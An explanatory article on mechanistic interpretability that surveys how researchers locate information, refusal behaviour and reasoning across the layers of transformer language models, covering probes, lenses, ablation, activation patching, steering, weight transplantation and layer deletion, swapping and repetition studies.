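# Where capabilities and values are located across the layers of transformer language models

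## What does it mean for something to be located in a layer?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Almost all are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. The layers share one design but differ in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, and many of the openly available models that researchers study have around 30. Engineers choose the design and the training procedure, but they don't assign jobs to individual layers. Any division of work between layers arises during training, and researchers have to discover it afterwards.

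*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. One aim of the field is to discover where capabilities and values are located, and researchers often attach a depth to what they find. They may place the recognition of harmful requests in the early layers, or abstract rules in the middle layers, and some also ask where a model's character and values are located. Developers could use the answers to decide which layer to monitor, or which weights to protect during further training. But "located in layer 15" can refer to several different findings, and an experiment that establishes one of them may not establish the others, because of how a transformer carries information from earlier layers to later ones.

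### One token's path through the stack

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In "The Colosseum is in", the last token is "in". A lookup table called the embedding matrix turns this token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the model's running record at each token position. At this point, the vector holds little more than the identity of the word "in".

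Each layer then makes two additions to the record. The first comes from several attention heads working in parallel. Each head scores the earlier positions for relevance and copies a transformed part of their streams to the current position. One head might bring over information about the Colosseum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which established this way of describing transformers, calls moving information the fundamental action of a head. The second addition comes from the MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes one position at a time. Its first set of weights responds to patterns in the vector, and its second set adds a particular vector for each pattern present. Given a landmark and a question about its location, the MLP might add something close to "Rome".

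Write $x_{\ell-1}$ for the stream before layer $\ell$ and $x_\ell$ for the stream after it. Leaving out a rescaling step before each part, the two additions are

$$x_\ell^{\text{mid}} = x_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(x_{\ell-1}), \qquad x_\ell = x_\ell^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell^{\text{mid}}),$$

where the attention term also draws on the streams at earlier positions. After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) converts the stream into one score for each item in the vocabulary, and a standard function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With $a_k$ for the attention output of layer $k$ and $m_k$ for its MLP output, the whole history of the stream fits in one line:

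$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

The residual stream at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the preceding layers have added. It is also the only channel between layers, a property that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. If layer 20 uses a result from layer 3, it gets that result from the stream.

Addition explains why early results stay readable. Suppose layer 3 writes something along a direction $d$ in the vector space. The amount of $d$ in the stream at a later layer $\ell$ is

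$$d \cdot x_\ell = d \cdot x_3 + \sum_{k=4}^{\ell} d \cdot (a_k + m_k).$$

If the layers in between write nothing along $d$, the sum is zero and layer 30 reads exactly what layer 3 wrote. They can avoid writing along $d$ because a single head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a much larger space. In a network without addition, each layer would replace the previous layer's output, and a result from layer 3 would reach layer 30 only if every layer in between reproduced it.

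*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and describes the additive structure as ensuring that information is preserved. That is a little too strong, because a later layer can subtract what an earlier one added. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this, apparently to free up space. Still, information persists by default, which makes it hard to say which layer it is located in.

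### Methods for reading a layer

The oldest method is the probe. A researcher runs the model on a few hundred harmful and harmless requests, saves the stream at layer 15 for each one, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier usually computes a weighted sum of the stream's numbers and compares it with a threshold. If it accurately classifies new requests, then layer 15 holds the distinction in an easily readable form. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

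A powerful probe can learn the task by itself, so careful researchers also train probes on scrambled labels and check that these fail. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a successful probe shows only a correlation between the activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs) and the labels. The model may not use what the probe finds. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), for instance, the relation between a concept and its parent category could often be read from the activations of the model Qwen3 14B, but editing the corresponding directions only weakly affected the words it predicted.

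A probe's result also depends on its input. The stream after layer 15 contains the outputs of all fifteen layers, so a probe there may detect something that layer 2 wrote. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) therefore probe the additions $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ separately from the stream. They then measure how much easier the stream becomes to classify after each addition. An MLP output may contain plenty of information about harmfulness and still make the stream no easier to classify, because the stream already had that information.

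A lens needs no labelled examples. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's final step directly to the stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the layers in between, and produces a ranked list of vocabulary words. After "The Colosseum is in", the list at a late layer would ideally have "Rome" near the top. The method assumes that the stream uses the same coordinates at every layer, which is less accurate for earlier layers. On a sample text in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, whereas the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, did. The Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, uses a different correction, based on the average effect of a layer's activations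 on later output. An unreadable result from any of these lenses is weak evidence that a layer holds nothing, since a lens shows only what single vocabulary items can express.

### Methods for changing a layer

To find out whether a model uses something, a researcher has to interfere with it. In ablation, the researcher removes a part of the model and measures how much worse the model performs. The part can be a whole layer, a single head, or one direction $u$ of length 1 in the stream, which is removed by $x \leftarrow x - (x \cdot u)\,u$. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) also use a finer version, in which they subtract one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer and recompute only that later layer. This shows how much the later layer relies directly on the earlier one.

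If a behaviour breaks after an ablation, it depended on the removed part, at least for the prompts tested. But ablating a part removes everything it was doing. The activations for the Colosseum prompt also encode that the sentence is in English and that it states a fact about a place, and losing any of this could make the answer wrong.

Activation patching gives more control because it swaps one specific fact and leaves the rest alone. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure with the same landmark. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the output of one MLP with the saved version. If the score of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, this MLP output carries information about which landmark the sentence names. A patching result always concerns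 the difference between two prompts. Both prompts here are English, so this experiment would not reveal the parts of the model that recognise the sentence as English.

The direction of the swap also matters. Copying activations from a working run into a spoiled one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse swap tests whether the originals were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's activation alone brings back the right answer, because that activation already reflects the head's output, so an experimenter who ran only the first test would find the neuron and miss the head. The second test finds both, because spoiling either one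 removes the right answer.

In steering, researchers add a vector to the stream, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$, and observe how the text changes as the strength $\alpha$ grows. A common choice for $v$ is the average activation on one kind of prompt minus the average on another, such as harmful minus harmless. Success shows that the later layers respond to this direction, but not that the model normally moves along $v$ or that the steered layer computed it. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the effects depend heavily on layer, strength, prompts and architecture, and that steering may suppress a symptom without changing the underlying computation.

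None of these methods shows where training put a behaviour. To find that, researchers compare two models with the same architecture, usually a base model, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained one, further trained to behave as an assistant. Weight transplantation copies selected weights from one into the other. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copy weights from a safety-trained model into a counterpart without that training and count how many harmful requests the hybrid refuses. Since everything else stays fixed, any increase in refusals comes from the transplanted weights.

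*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for single heads and neurons. Its rationale is that a component that looks decisive in an activation experiment may only collect or amplify signals from lower in the network, while the ability is stored elsewhere. A weakness of transplants is that the new weights must work with the old ones around them. In five of the six searches that Zong and colleagues ran, adding more safety-trained blocks could make the hybrid refuse less.

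### Three senses of "located"

A claim that something is located in a layer can mean that the information can be read there, which probes and lenses test. It can also mean that changing the residual stream there changes behaviour, which patching, steering and ablating a direction test. Or it can mean that the weights that produce the behaviour are there. Transplanting weights tests this last claim most directly. Deleting a layer gives partial evidence, since it shows that the model needs the layer's weights but doesn't show what training changed in them.

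One might expect the three to coincide. A network small enough to check by hand shows that they need not.

A toy model has four layers and a stream with two slots, both starting at 0. Layer 1 writes a 1 in the first slot when a request is harmful. Layer 3 copies the first slot into the second. Layers 2 and 4 add nothing. The output step reads only the second slot and produces a refusal if it contains a 1. For a harmful request, the experiments give the following results.

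| Layer | Stream after it | Probe on first slot | Erasing first slot after it | Deleting the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | succeeds | refusal lost | refusal lost |
| 2 | (1, 0) | succeeds | refusal lost | no effect |
| 3 | (1, 1) | succeeds | no effect | refusal lost |
| 4 | (1, 1) | succeeds | no effect | no effect |

The probe would place harmfulness in all four layers, with no peak. Erasing the first slot points to the states after layers 1 and 2, while deleting layers points to layers 1 and 3. Layer 2 does nothing, and the information only passes through it. But harmfulness is readable there and erasing it there stops the refusal, so a researcher with a probe and an ablation tool could reasonably argue that harmfulness is located in layer 2.

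The effect of erasing a slot depends on which slot it is as well as on the layer. After layer 3, the first slot still holds its 1, but no later component reads it, so erasing it has no effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls a direction of this kind causally disconnected. Erasing the second slot at that point does remove the refusal. A logit lens picks up only what the output step reads, so it would show nothing until after layer 3, two layers after the probe first succeeded.

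The result of transplanting a layer also depends on what the receiving model already contains. Suppose an earlier version of the network, from before its safety training, already had the current layer 1 but had an empty layer 3. Transplanting the trained layer 3 into it would produce full refusal, and transplanting layer 1 would change nothing. If the earlier version had lacked both, neither transplant would have worked alone.

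Real models show something like this arrangement. Weng and colleagues studied 18 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Harmfulness was easiest to read from attention outputs, most clearly in early layers, and was already readable in the base models. The additions that favoured refusal words over compliance words came mainly from MLPs near the top of the stack, and post-training strengthened them in all 18 pairs. Attention lower down affects refusal partly through these MLPs. When the researchers interfered with that attention, the refusal score shifted, and resetting the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of the shift.

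However, the refusal score is a logit-lens-type measurement, which works best near the top layers, so it could miss preparation for refusal that takes another form in earlier layers. This bias weakens the claim that refusal arises late more than it weakens the comparison before and after post-training, because that comparison uses the same score for both models.

Activations can also affect a model's answer when probes read them poorly, which is the reverse of the mismatch in the toy network. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions affected the answer, although probes read the count from them poorly. In the final layers, probes read the count well, but activations at those positions no longer affected the answer.

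### Relative depth and the missing border of the middle

Layer numbers are hard to compare across models because models differ in depth. Layer 24 is a quarter of the way up a 96-layer model but close to the top of a 28-layer one. Researchers therefore use relative depth, the layer's number divided by the number of layers, though conventions vary slightly. Weng and colleagues count from 0 and divide by the number of layers minus one, so the first layer is at 0 and the last is at 1. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports 25 evenly spaced layers on a scale from 0 to 100. Relative depth makes positions comparable, but layers at the same relative depth may do different work in different models.

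No such convention exists for the word "middle". Zhang and colleagues attribute abstract reasoning to the middle layers without giving a numerical border. Kowshik and Loftus (2024), in *Transformer Stages*, a summary for a university course, call one stage of processing "early-to-middle" and the next "middle-to-late", which splits the middle between them. Zong and colleagues apply the term to two different groups of layers in one study. One experiment transplants five consecutive layers labeled "mid5", while their main finding about "mid-network" weights concerns layers 8 to 11, counting from 0. Those four layers are at a relative depth of 32 to 43 percent in their 28-layer models and 28 to 38 percent in their 32-layer models. Dividing either stack into equal thirds would put the border between the first and second thirds inside this group.

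## What do early, middle and late layers do?

An early answer came from BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018 that predicts missing words instead of the next word. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick trained probes on its layers. Going up the layers, parts of speech became readable first, then sentence structure, then aspects of meaning such as who did what to whom. Older language software followed the same order, so the result suggested that BERT also works from grammar to meaning. But probes don't measure what a layer contributes, so researchers also began to remove layers and change their order.

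### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, two older families of openly available models with between 12 and 48 layers. To delete a layer, they set its additions to zero, so that the residual stream passed through unchanged. To swap two neighbours, they ran layer $\ell+1$ before layer $\ell$. They did this at every depth, without further training, and compared the predictions with those of the intact model. They measured how often the most likely next token stayed the same. They also measured KL divergence, which is how far one probability distribution departs from another, and which also detects changes that don't affect the most likely token.

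Models with one layer deleted or two layers swapped kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top predictions. This range can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined every model, spreading its predictions thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, although the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. In the middle layers, swapping two did less damage than deleting one. Scores on three standard benchmarks followed the same pattern.

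*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* had already reported a similar result for deleting layers. In its experiments, only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The idea for the test came from a 2016 study of image networks, which found that networks whose layers add to a running record still worked after layers were deleted, while networks without this structure did not.

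In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov and colleagues removed a growing share of the layers from several models and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Accuracy stayed roughly flat and then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after they removed about half the layers in Llama-2 models, 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in Qwen models.

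### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues took the sensitivity of the first and last layers as a sign that layers at different depths do different kinds of work. They proposed four stages and looked for evidence of each in up to 16 models from five families, the largest of which had 6.9 billion parameters.

The researchers call the earliest stage detokenization. Tokenizers often split a word such as "circumnavigate" into several pieces, and the model has to join them before it can treat them as one word. Attention in early layers went mostly to nearby tokens and became less local with depth. In layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, the researchers found an attention head that seems to do some of the joining. On the last piece of a split word, it attended most strongly to the word's first piece, and it showed no such pattern on random tokens. They regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding,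 which would explain why every model needs it.

The next stage, feature engineering, lasts until about the midpoint, and in it the model computes what words mean in context. Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, which "bank" does not in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then declined. The logit lens produced no confident prediction at these depths, so the researchers concluded that the model had information about meaning but was not yet using it to choose a word. The probe result is the stronger evidence, because the logit lens can miss a prediction that is already present in another form.

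From around the midpoint, the lens's predictions begin to approach the final ones. Lad and colleagues call this stage prediction ensembling, and their evidence comes from single neurons. A neuron is one unit of an MLP, and when it is active it adds a fixed vector to the stream. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens' scores it raises. Prediction neurons, which strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, start to appear near the midpoint and are most common at about 85 percent of depth.

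To test whether prediction neurons work together, the researchers trained probes to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of these neurons beat probes on single ones, which fits the idea that many small contributions add up to a prediction. The group probes sometimes also beat the model's own top prediction, but that comparison is a little unfair because the probe answers one yes-or-no question while the model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

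In the last few layers, suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons. The MLP outputs also grow larger and the predictions more confident. Lad and colleagues named this stage residual sharpening and tested it by running each layer in a block of five twice in a row. When the block was in the second half of the model, the final predictions were more confident than the unmodified model's.

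The layer deletions only distinguish the ends of the stack from the middle. The evidence for the borders between the four stages comes from attention patterns, probes and neuron counts, most of which change gradually with depth. Lad and colleagues say that the borders are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. The conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), renames the last stage "residual calibration" and calls the scheme "a hypothesis", while the earlier abstract called it "a framework".

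### Why the middle can lose a layer

Even if the middle layers compute what a text means, deleting one of them can appear to do little damage, partly because of how the damage is measured. Suppose that twelve layers together produce the answer "Rome", each adding 0.5 to its logit lead over "Milan", for a total lead of 6. No single layer is necessary, since deleting one leaves a lead of 5.5 and "Rome" is still the top prediction. But the odds of "Rome" against "Milan" fall from about 400 to 1 to about 245 to 1, a change that KL divergence registers and a count of top predictions does not.

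The same reasoning explains why swapping is gentler than deleting. Write $g_i(x)$ for everything that layer $i$ adds when it receives the stream $x$. Two layers in their normal order produce

$$x + g_1(x) + g_2\big(x + g_1(x)\big).$$

If layer 1's addition, $g_1(x)$, hardly affects what layer 2 adds, then $g_2(x + g_1(x)) \approx g_2(x)$. If layer 2's addition also hardly affects what layer 1 adds, either order gives roughly $x + g_1(x) + g_2(x)$, so swapping the layers changes little. Deleting layer 1 still loses $g_1(x)$. But if layer 2 depends on a result that layer 1 has just computed, swapping the layers and deleting layer 1 both do harm.

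In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured how much layers build on one another in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They ran the model on ten grade-school maths problems, skipped one layer at a time, and recorded how much the additions of every later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed them a good deal. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although it affected the prediction of the current token just as much. The upper layers therefore resemble the twelve in the "Rome" example, where each layer makes its own contribution to the final scores.

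In another version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model now had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The upper layers' computations seem useful for the current token but of little use for the tokens that follow. Also at about the midpoint, the layers' additions became smaller relative to the stream, and the logit lens began to converge on the final prediction. The additions became relatively smaller partly just because the stream grows as layers add to it, and because a standard training technique discourages later layers from making proportionally larger additions.

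This explains the upper half better than the lower half. Layers in the lower half do build on earlier results, yet Lad and colleagues could still remove most of them one at a time without much harm. The two studies' methods may explain the discrepancy. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change across all tokens and prompts, because a layer might be needed only occasionally, while Lad and colleagues averaged over a million tokens of ordinary text. A layer that is essential for one token in a hundred would look important by the largest change but expendable by the average. Lad and colleagues also suggest that later layers may partly repair the damage from removing an earlier one.

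### Do harder problems use more depth?

A model that works in steps must identify Shakespeare before it can say in which country the author of *Hamlet* was born. A layer can only use results already in the residual stream, so the second step must happen in a later layer than the first. Such a model should therefore rely more on its later layers for questions with more steps.

Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score,

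$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell},$$

where $e_\ell$ is the effect of skipping layer $\ell$ on later layers at later positions. It is the average layer number, weighted by importance. If only layers 10 and 30 matter and they matter equally, the score is 20. If layer 30 becomes three times as important as layer 10, it rises to 25.

The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of steps in questions about linked facts. Twenty examples per level are too few to rule out a small trend, but a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result. The researchers erased the information at one token after a given layer to find how deep in the model it was still used. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle layers, and those belonging to later operations did not matter any deeper in the model than the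 others.

Deeper models also seem to spread similar work over more layers. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations at each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from those at each layer of the much shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. This gives some support for comparing models by relative depth, at least within one family.

Studies that skip or rearrange layers generally find that maths suffers far more than other tasks. Gromov and colleagues could remove half of a model's layers with little effect on its MMLU score, but its maths performance suffered. Even so, Csordás and colleagues found no sign that mathematical reasoning needs all of a model's layers, although they chose maths problems because these seemed likely to need them.

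Answer length may explain part of the difference. A multiple-choice answer can be a single token, while a worked solution has many, each of which becomes input for the next. Suppose a damaged model keeps its original top prediction for 95 percent of tokens. If the changes were independent, it would reproduce a 50-token solution exactly about 8 percent of the time. Many of the changes would be harmless, but a single wrong digit can spoil the result. A drop in maths scores is therefore weak evidence about where reasoning happens, and ablating specific components gives a more precise test.

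A model also needs fewer layers when it writes out its solution. Each intermediate result is fed back in as text and passes through every layer again, so the model can carry out a long calculation even if it does about the same amount of work per token.

The fixed use of depth doesn't seem to follow from the transformer design alone. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths problems, later steps of a calculation used more layers. The effect was strongest in MoEUT, a design that reuses the same weights at several depths, and in models that did not have to learn to predict the question. Further training of a Llama model mostly did not produce the effect. The researchers examined only four examples, but the contrast suggests that learning to predict general text encourages a fixed use of depth that later training doesn't easily change.

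### Skipping, swapping and replacing

Researchers who call two layers redundant may mean different things. Garcia (2026) compared two tests of redundancy in *No Free Swap*. In a swap, two layers trade places and both still run. In a replacement, a copy of one layer takes the other's place. In the notation above, replacing layer 1 with a copy of layer 2 gives about $x + 2g_2(x)$ when the additions hardly affect each other, so layer 1's contribution is missing and layer 2's is doubled. Two layers that do entirely different things can therefore pass the swap test and fail the replacement test.

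In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, the tests largely agreed. In most pairs of layers between 3 and 12, either layer could replace the other with little change to the predictions. In two Pythia models, Garcia found that the gap between the tests' results widened during training. This may mean that the layers' functions grew more different while their order continued to matter little.

Garcia then used the tests to choose which layers to delete from two models with about 8 billion parameters each. The table shows how much removing three layers raised perplexity on Wikipedia text, with layers numbered from 0. For comparison, it includes one random choice and SLEB, a method that tries out deletions directly and remeasures after each one.

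| How the layers were chosen | Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Swap test | 15, 17, 20: +10.2% | 24, 25, 26: +40.3% |
| Replacement test | 28, 31, 32: +48.1% | 9, 10, 11: +39.1% |
| SLEB | 17, 18, 19: +11.2% | 10, 11, 25: +28.3% |
| Random choice | 10, 20, 25: +17.2% | 14, 19, 22: +40.4% |

In Qwen3-8B, removing the three layers chosen by the replacement test did more harm than removing three random layers. The swap test did much better, but its figure of 10.2 percent depends on choosing all three layers from one cluster. When Garcia spread the choices out, the figure rose to 15.3 percent, not far below that for random layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, both tests did only slightly better than random choice when Garcia removed three layers, but clearly better with five removed.

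The Llama results also show that the rise in perplexity from deleting a layer reveals little about the layer's function. The swap test selected layers at 75 to 81 percent of depth, and the replacement test selected layers at 28 to 34 percent. If the four stages are roughly right, these groups have different functions, yet deleting either group raised perplexity by about the same amount.

Deleting several layers together can raise perplexity by more than the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone. In GPT-2 Medium, deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 separately raised perplexity by 5.1, 6.5 and 5.4 percent, a sum of 17 percent, while deleting all three together raised it by 22.3 percent. One would expect this if each layer can partly compensate for the loss of the others.

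### Running a block twice

Researchers can also send the stream through some layers a second time. In mid-2024, David Noel Ng copied a block of seven middle layers in Qwen2-72B without changing any weights, and the resulting model took first place on a public leaderboard for open models. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), Ng tried the same on Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. Ng tested repeating every contiguous block, along with thousands of more elaborate arrangements, on 16 maths questions and 16 questions about people's emotions in social scenes. Ng then tested the 397 most promising candidates on 120 maths questions and 139 social scenes.

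The arrangements that best balanced size and score each repeated a single block of layers near the middle. Repeating only layer 33, which is 52 percent of the way through the model, raised the emotion score by 0.095 and the maths score by 0.018, on scales where 1 is full marks. Repeating layers 26 to 33 raised them by 0.101 and 0.028. Ng concludes that a small group of layers around 30 to 34 carries out a complete reasoning operation, which the model benefits from performing twice.

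The evidence for this is limited. Nearly all of the gain was in the emotion score, and most of that came from one layer. The maths gain of 0.028 amounts to about three questions out of 120. The small tests that guided the search were also unreliable. On the 16 social scenes, repeating any single layer raised the emotion score by at most 0.013, yet repeating layer 33 later raised it by 0.095 on the larger set.

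Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, mapped Qwen3-8B in a similar way. They repeated or skipped every contiguous block of layers and measured accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They found borders at layer 6 (17 percent of depth) and layer 25 (69 percent). Accuracy collapsed when they repeated or skipped a block that included layers from both sides of layer 6, while skipping layers beyond layer 25 was roughly harmless. The best block to repeat was layers 18 to 22. They found the same two borders when they compared the word predictions that each layer's activations would produce, but they describe the link as correlational because it comes from one model and one benchmark.

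Garcia's deletions in the same model independently support the lower border. Removing layer 6 raised perplexity by 73.9 percent, while removing layer 7 raised it by 9.6 percent and layer 17 by 2.5 percent. Anthropic's researchers also divided the layers of Claude models into early, workspace and late regimes, using different methods.

Garcia's results also complicate Ng's interpretation. Layers 18 to 20 of Qwen3-8B belong to the best block to repeat, but they are also among the least harmful to delete. If a gain from repetition identified the layers that do the essential reasoning, deleting them should do substantial harm. The conflict is only partial, because perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on exam questions are different measures. Still, repeating a layer can evidently help even when deleting it does relatively little harm.

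A gain from repetition can have several causes. The simplest is a stronger push in the same direction. When a layer's own addition hardly changes its response, running it twice gives

$$x + g(x) + g\big(x + g(x)\big) \approx x + 2g(x),$$

which is the same as doubling its output once. To find out whether the second pass does any new work, a researcher could double the output without rerunning the layer and compare the scores.

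Repeating layers may also raise benchmark scores by sharpening the model's final predictions, which need not involve any additional reasoning. Lad and colleagues attribute to clearer predictions the gains they saw after repeating layers at 80 to 90 percent of depth, much later in the network than the blocks that worked best for Ng and for Westerhoff and colleagues.

Repeating layers sometimes improves only the format of a model's answers. Li and colleagues proposed PoLar, in which a small network called a router selects which layers to skip or repeat for each question. When Westerhoff and colleagues reproduced its results, they found that the router improved scores only by fixing badly formatted answers, and that one fixed arrangement of layers for all questions fixed them better. When the prompt already ensured the right format, the router's first choice was the ordinary pass through the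 layers in all six models they tested.

Searching separately for the best arrangement for each question produced larger gains, and harder questions needed more repeats. This can be consistent with the finding of Csordás and colleagues that difficulty makes no difference to how much depth a model uses, because a model that doesn't use extra depth by itself may still benefit when someone adds it. However, the search can only identify a successful arrangement if the correct answer is already known. With enough attempts at a multiple-choice question, some arrangement will produce the right option by luck, and harder questions may take more attempts.

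Westerhoff and colleagues found signs of both luck and real improvement. On MMLU-Pro, the successful arrangements depended more on the correct option's position than on its content, and undoing a single change usually brought the error back. But wrong answers close to the correct one were about 1.5 times as likely to be corrected as distant ones, which luck alone would not explain.

A reliable gain from repeating a block shows that the block can work on its own output and that its weights can move the residual stream further in a useful direction. This tells us something about the middle layers, because repeating blocks that cross the boundary between early and middle layers doesn't produce a reliable gain. It doesn't show that the ability is stored only in the middle layers, or that the block completes a whole step of reasoning.

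### Neurons that write in a shared basis

A layer can work in another position only if the layers above it can use what it writes there. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic Alignment Science Blog, November 2026) presents evidence that they often can. It examines what individual neurons add to the residual stream. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the text concerns a password cracker called John the Ripper and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the stack. The researchers describe the neurons as writing in an approximately fixed basis, meaning that a given direction in the stream stands for much the same thing at different depths.

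To see how much this explains, it helps to split a neuron's work into two parts. As Shone and Dunlap's companion post on safety applications describes it, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector, so the output of a whole MLP is

$$m(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i.$$

The vector $w_i$ determines what neuron $i$ writes to the residual stream, and the activation $a_i(x)$ determines how much of it, based on the neuron's input from the stream. Moving the neuron's output to another layer tests whether $w_i$ still means the same thing there, but keeps the value of $a_i(x)$ from the original layer.

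A swap changes both. Each swapped layer receives a different stream, so its neurons must also recognise the right patterns in unfamiliar input. For neighbouring layers in the middle of the stack, the input probably differs little, because each layer changes the stream only slightly. A shared basis and similar inputs would together explain much of why such swaps do little harm, but not all of it, because the finding concerns MLP neurons and layers also contain attention heads.

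The finding is less informative about deletion. A deleted layer writes nothing, so the model keeps working only if the missing contribution was small, other layers supply something similar, or later layers compensate. A shared basis may make it easier for layers to stand in for one another, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. The difference is clearest in the replacement test, where a copy of layer 20 in place of layer 10 may write in a form that every later layer can use but still write the wrong information.

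This is in some tension with the evidence for the tuned lens, which needed a separate correction for each layer because the logit lens failed at early layers. Shone and Dunlap cite that work as one reason researchers thought representations change from layer to layer. The two results may be compatible, because a lens reads the whole stream at once, and at an early layer the stream still lacks everything that later layers will add, even if each vector already in it keeps its meaning. Layer 6 of Qwen3-8B would be a good place to look more closely. If neurons' outputs kept their meaning when researchers moved them across that boundary, the basis would be the same on both sides, so the collapse there would have to result from what later layers require the stream to contain.

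## Are representations most abstract in the middle layers?

Lad and colleagues could read a word's sense most accurately from the middle layers, and many researchers describe the representations there as abstract. Testing this requires a definition of "abstract". A useful one is that a representation is abstract if it stays nearly the same when the wording, language or surface form of a text changes, but differs when the meaning changes. The second condition is needed because a layer that turned every text into the same vector would satisfy the first. Experiments on reasoning extend the definition to rules, which should be represented the same way whatever vocabulary expresses them.

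In *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, Lei and Cooper (2025) wrote 11 differently worded prompts about atomic numbers, such as "The atomic number of Mg is", and filled each with 50 chemical elements in turn. They recorded the residual stream at the last token in Llama-3.1-70B and plotted the 550 vectors in two dimensions. At layer 1 of 80, the points were grouped by wording, with all 50 elements in each group, whereas at layer 50 they were grouped by element, with all 11 wordings in each group. The points were still grouped by element at layer 80, so the plots suggest that abstraction arises before layer 50, but not that it disappears afterwards.

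### Which layer gives the best text embeddings?

Many applications represent a whole text by a single vector, called its embedding, and usually take it from a model's last layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested embeddings from every layer on 32 tasks from a public benchmark, which involve classifying texts, clustering them or ranking them by relevance. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which uses a running memory instead of attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, and the best layer was often near the middle. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percent.

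This comparison favours the intermediate layers somewhat, because the best of several dozen layers will often beat any one layer chosen in advance. But the advantage also appears at a consistent depth. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 32 tasks with larger models and found the best results at 25 to 75 percent of depth, where scores were 10 to 20 percent higher than in early and late layers.

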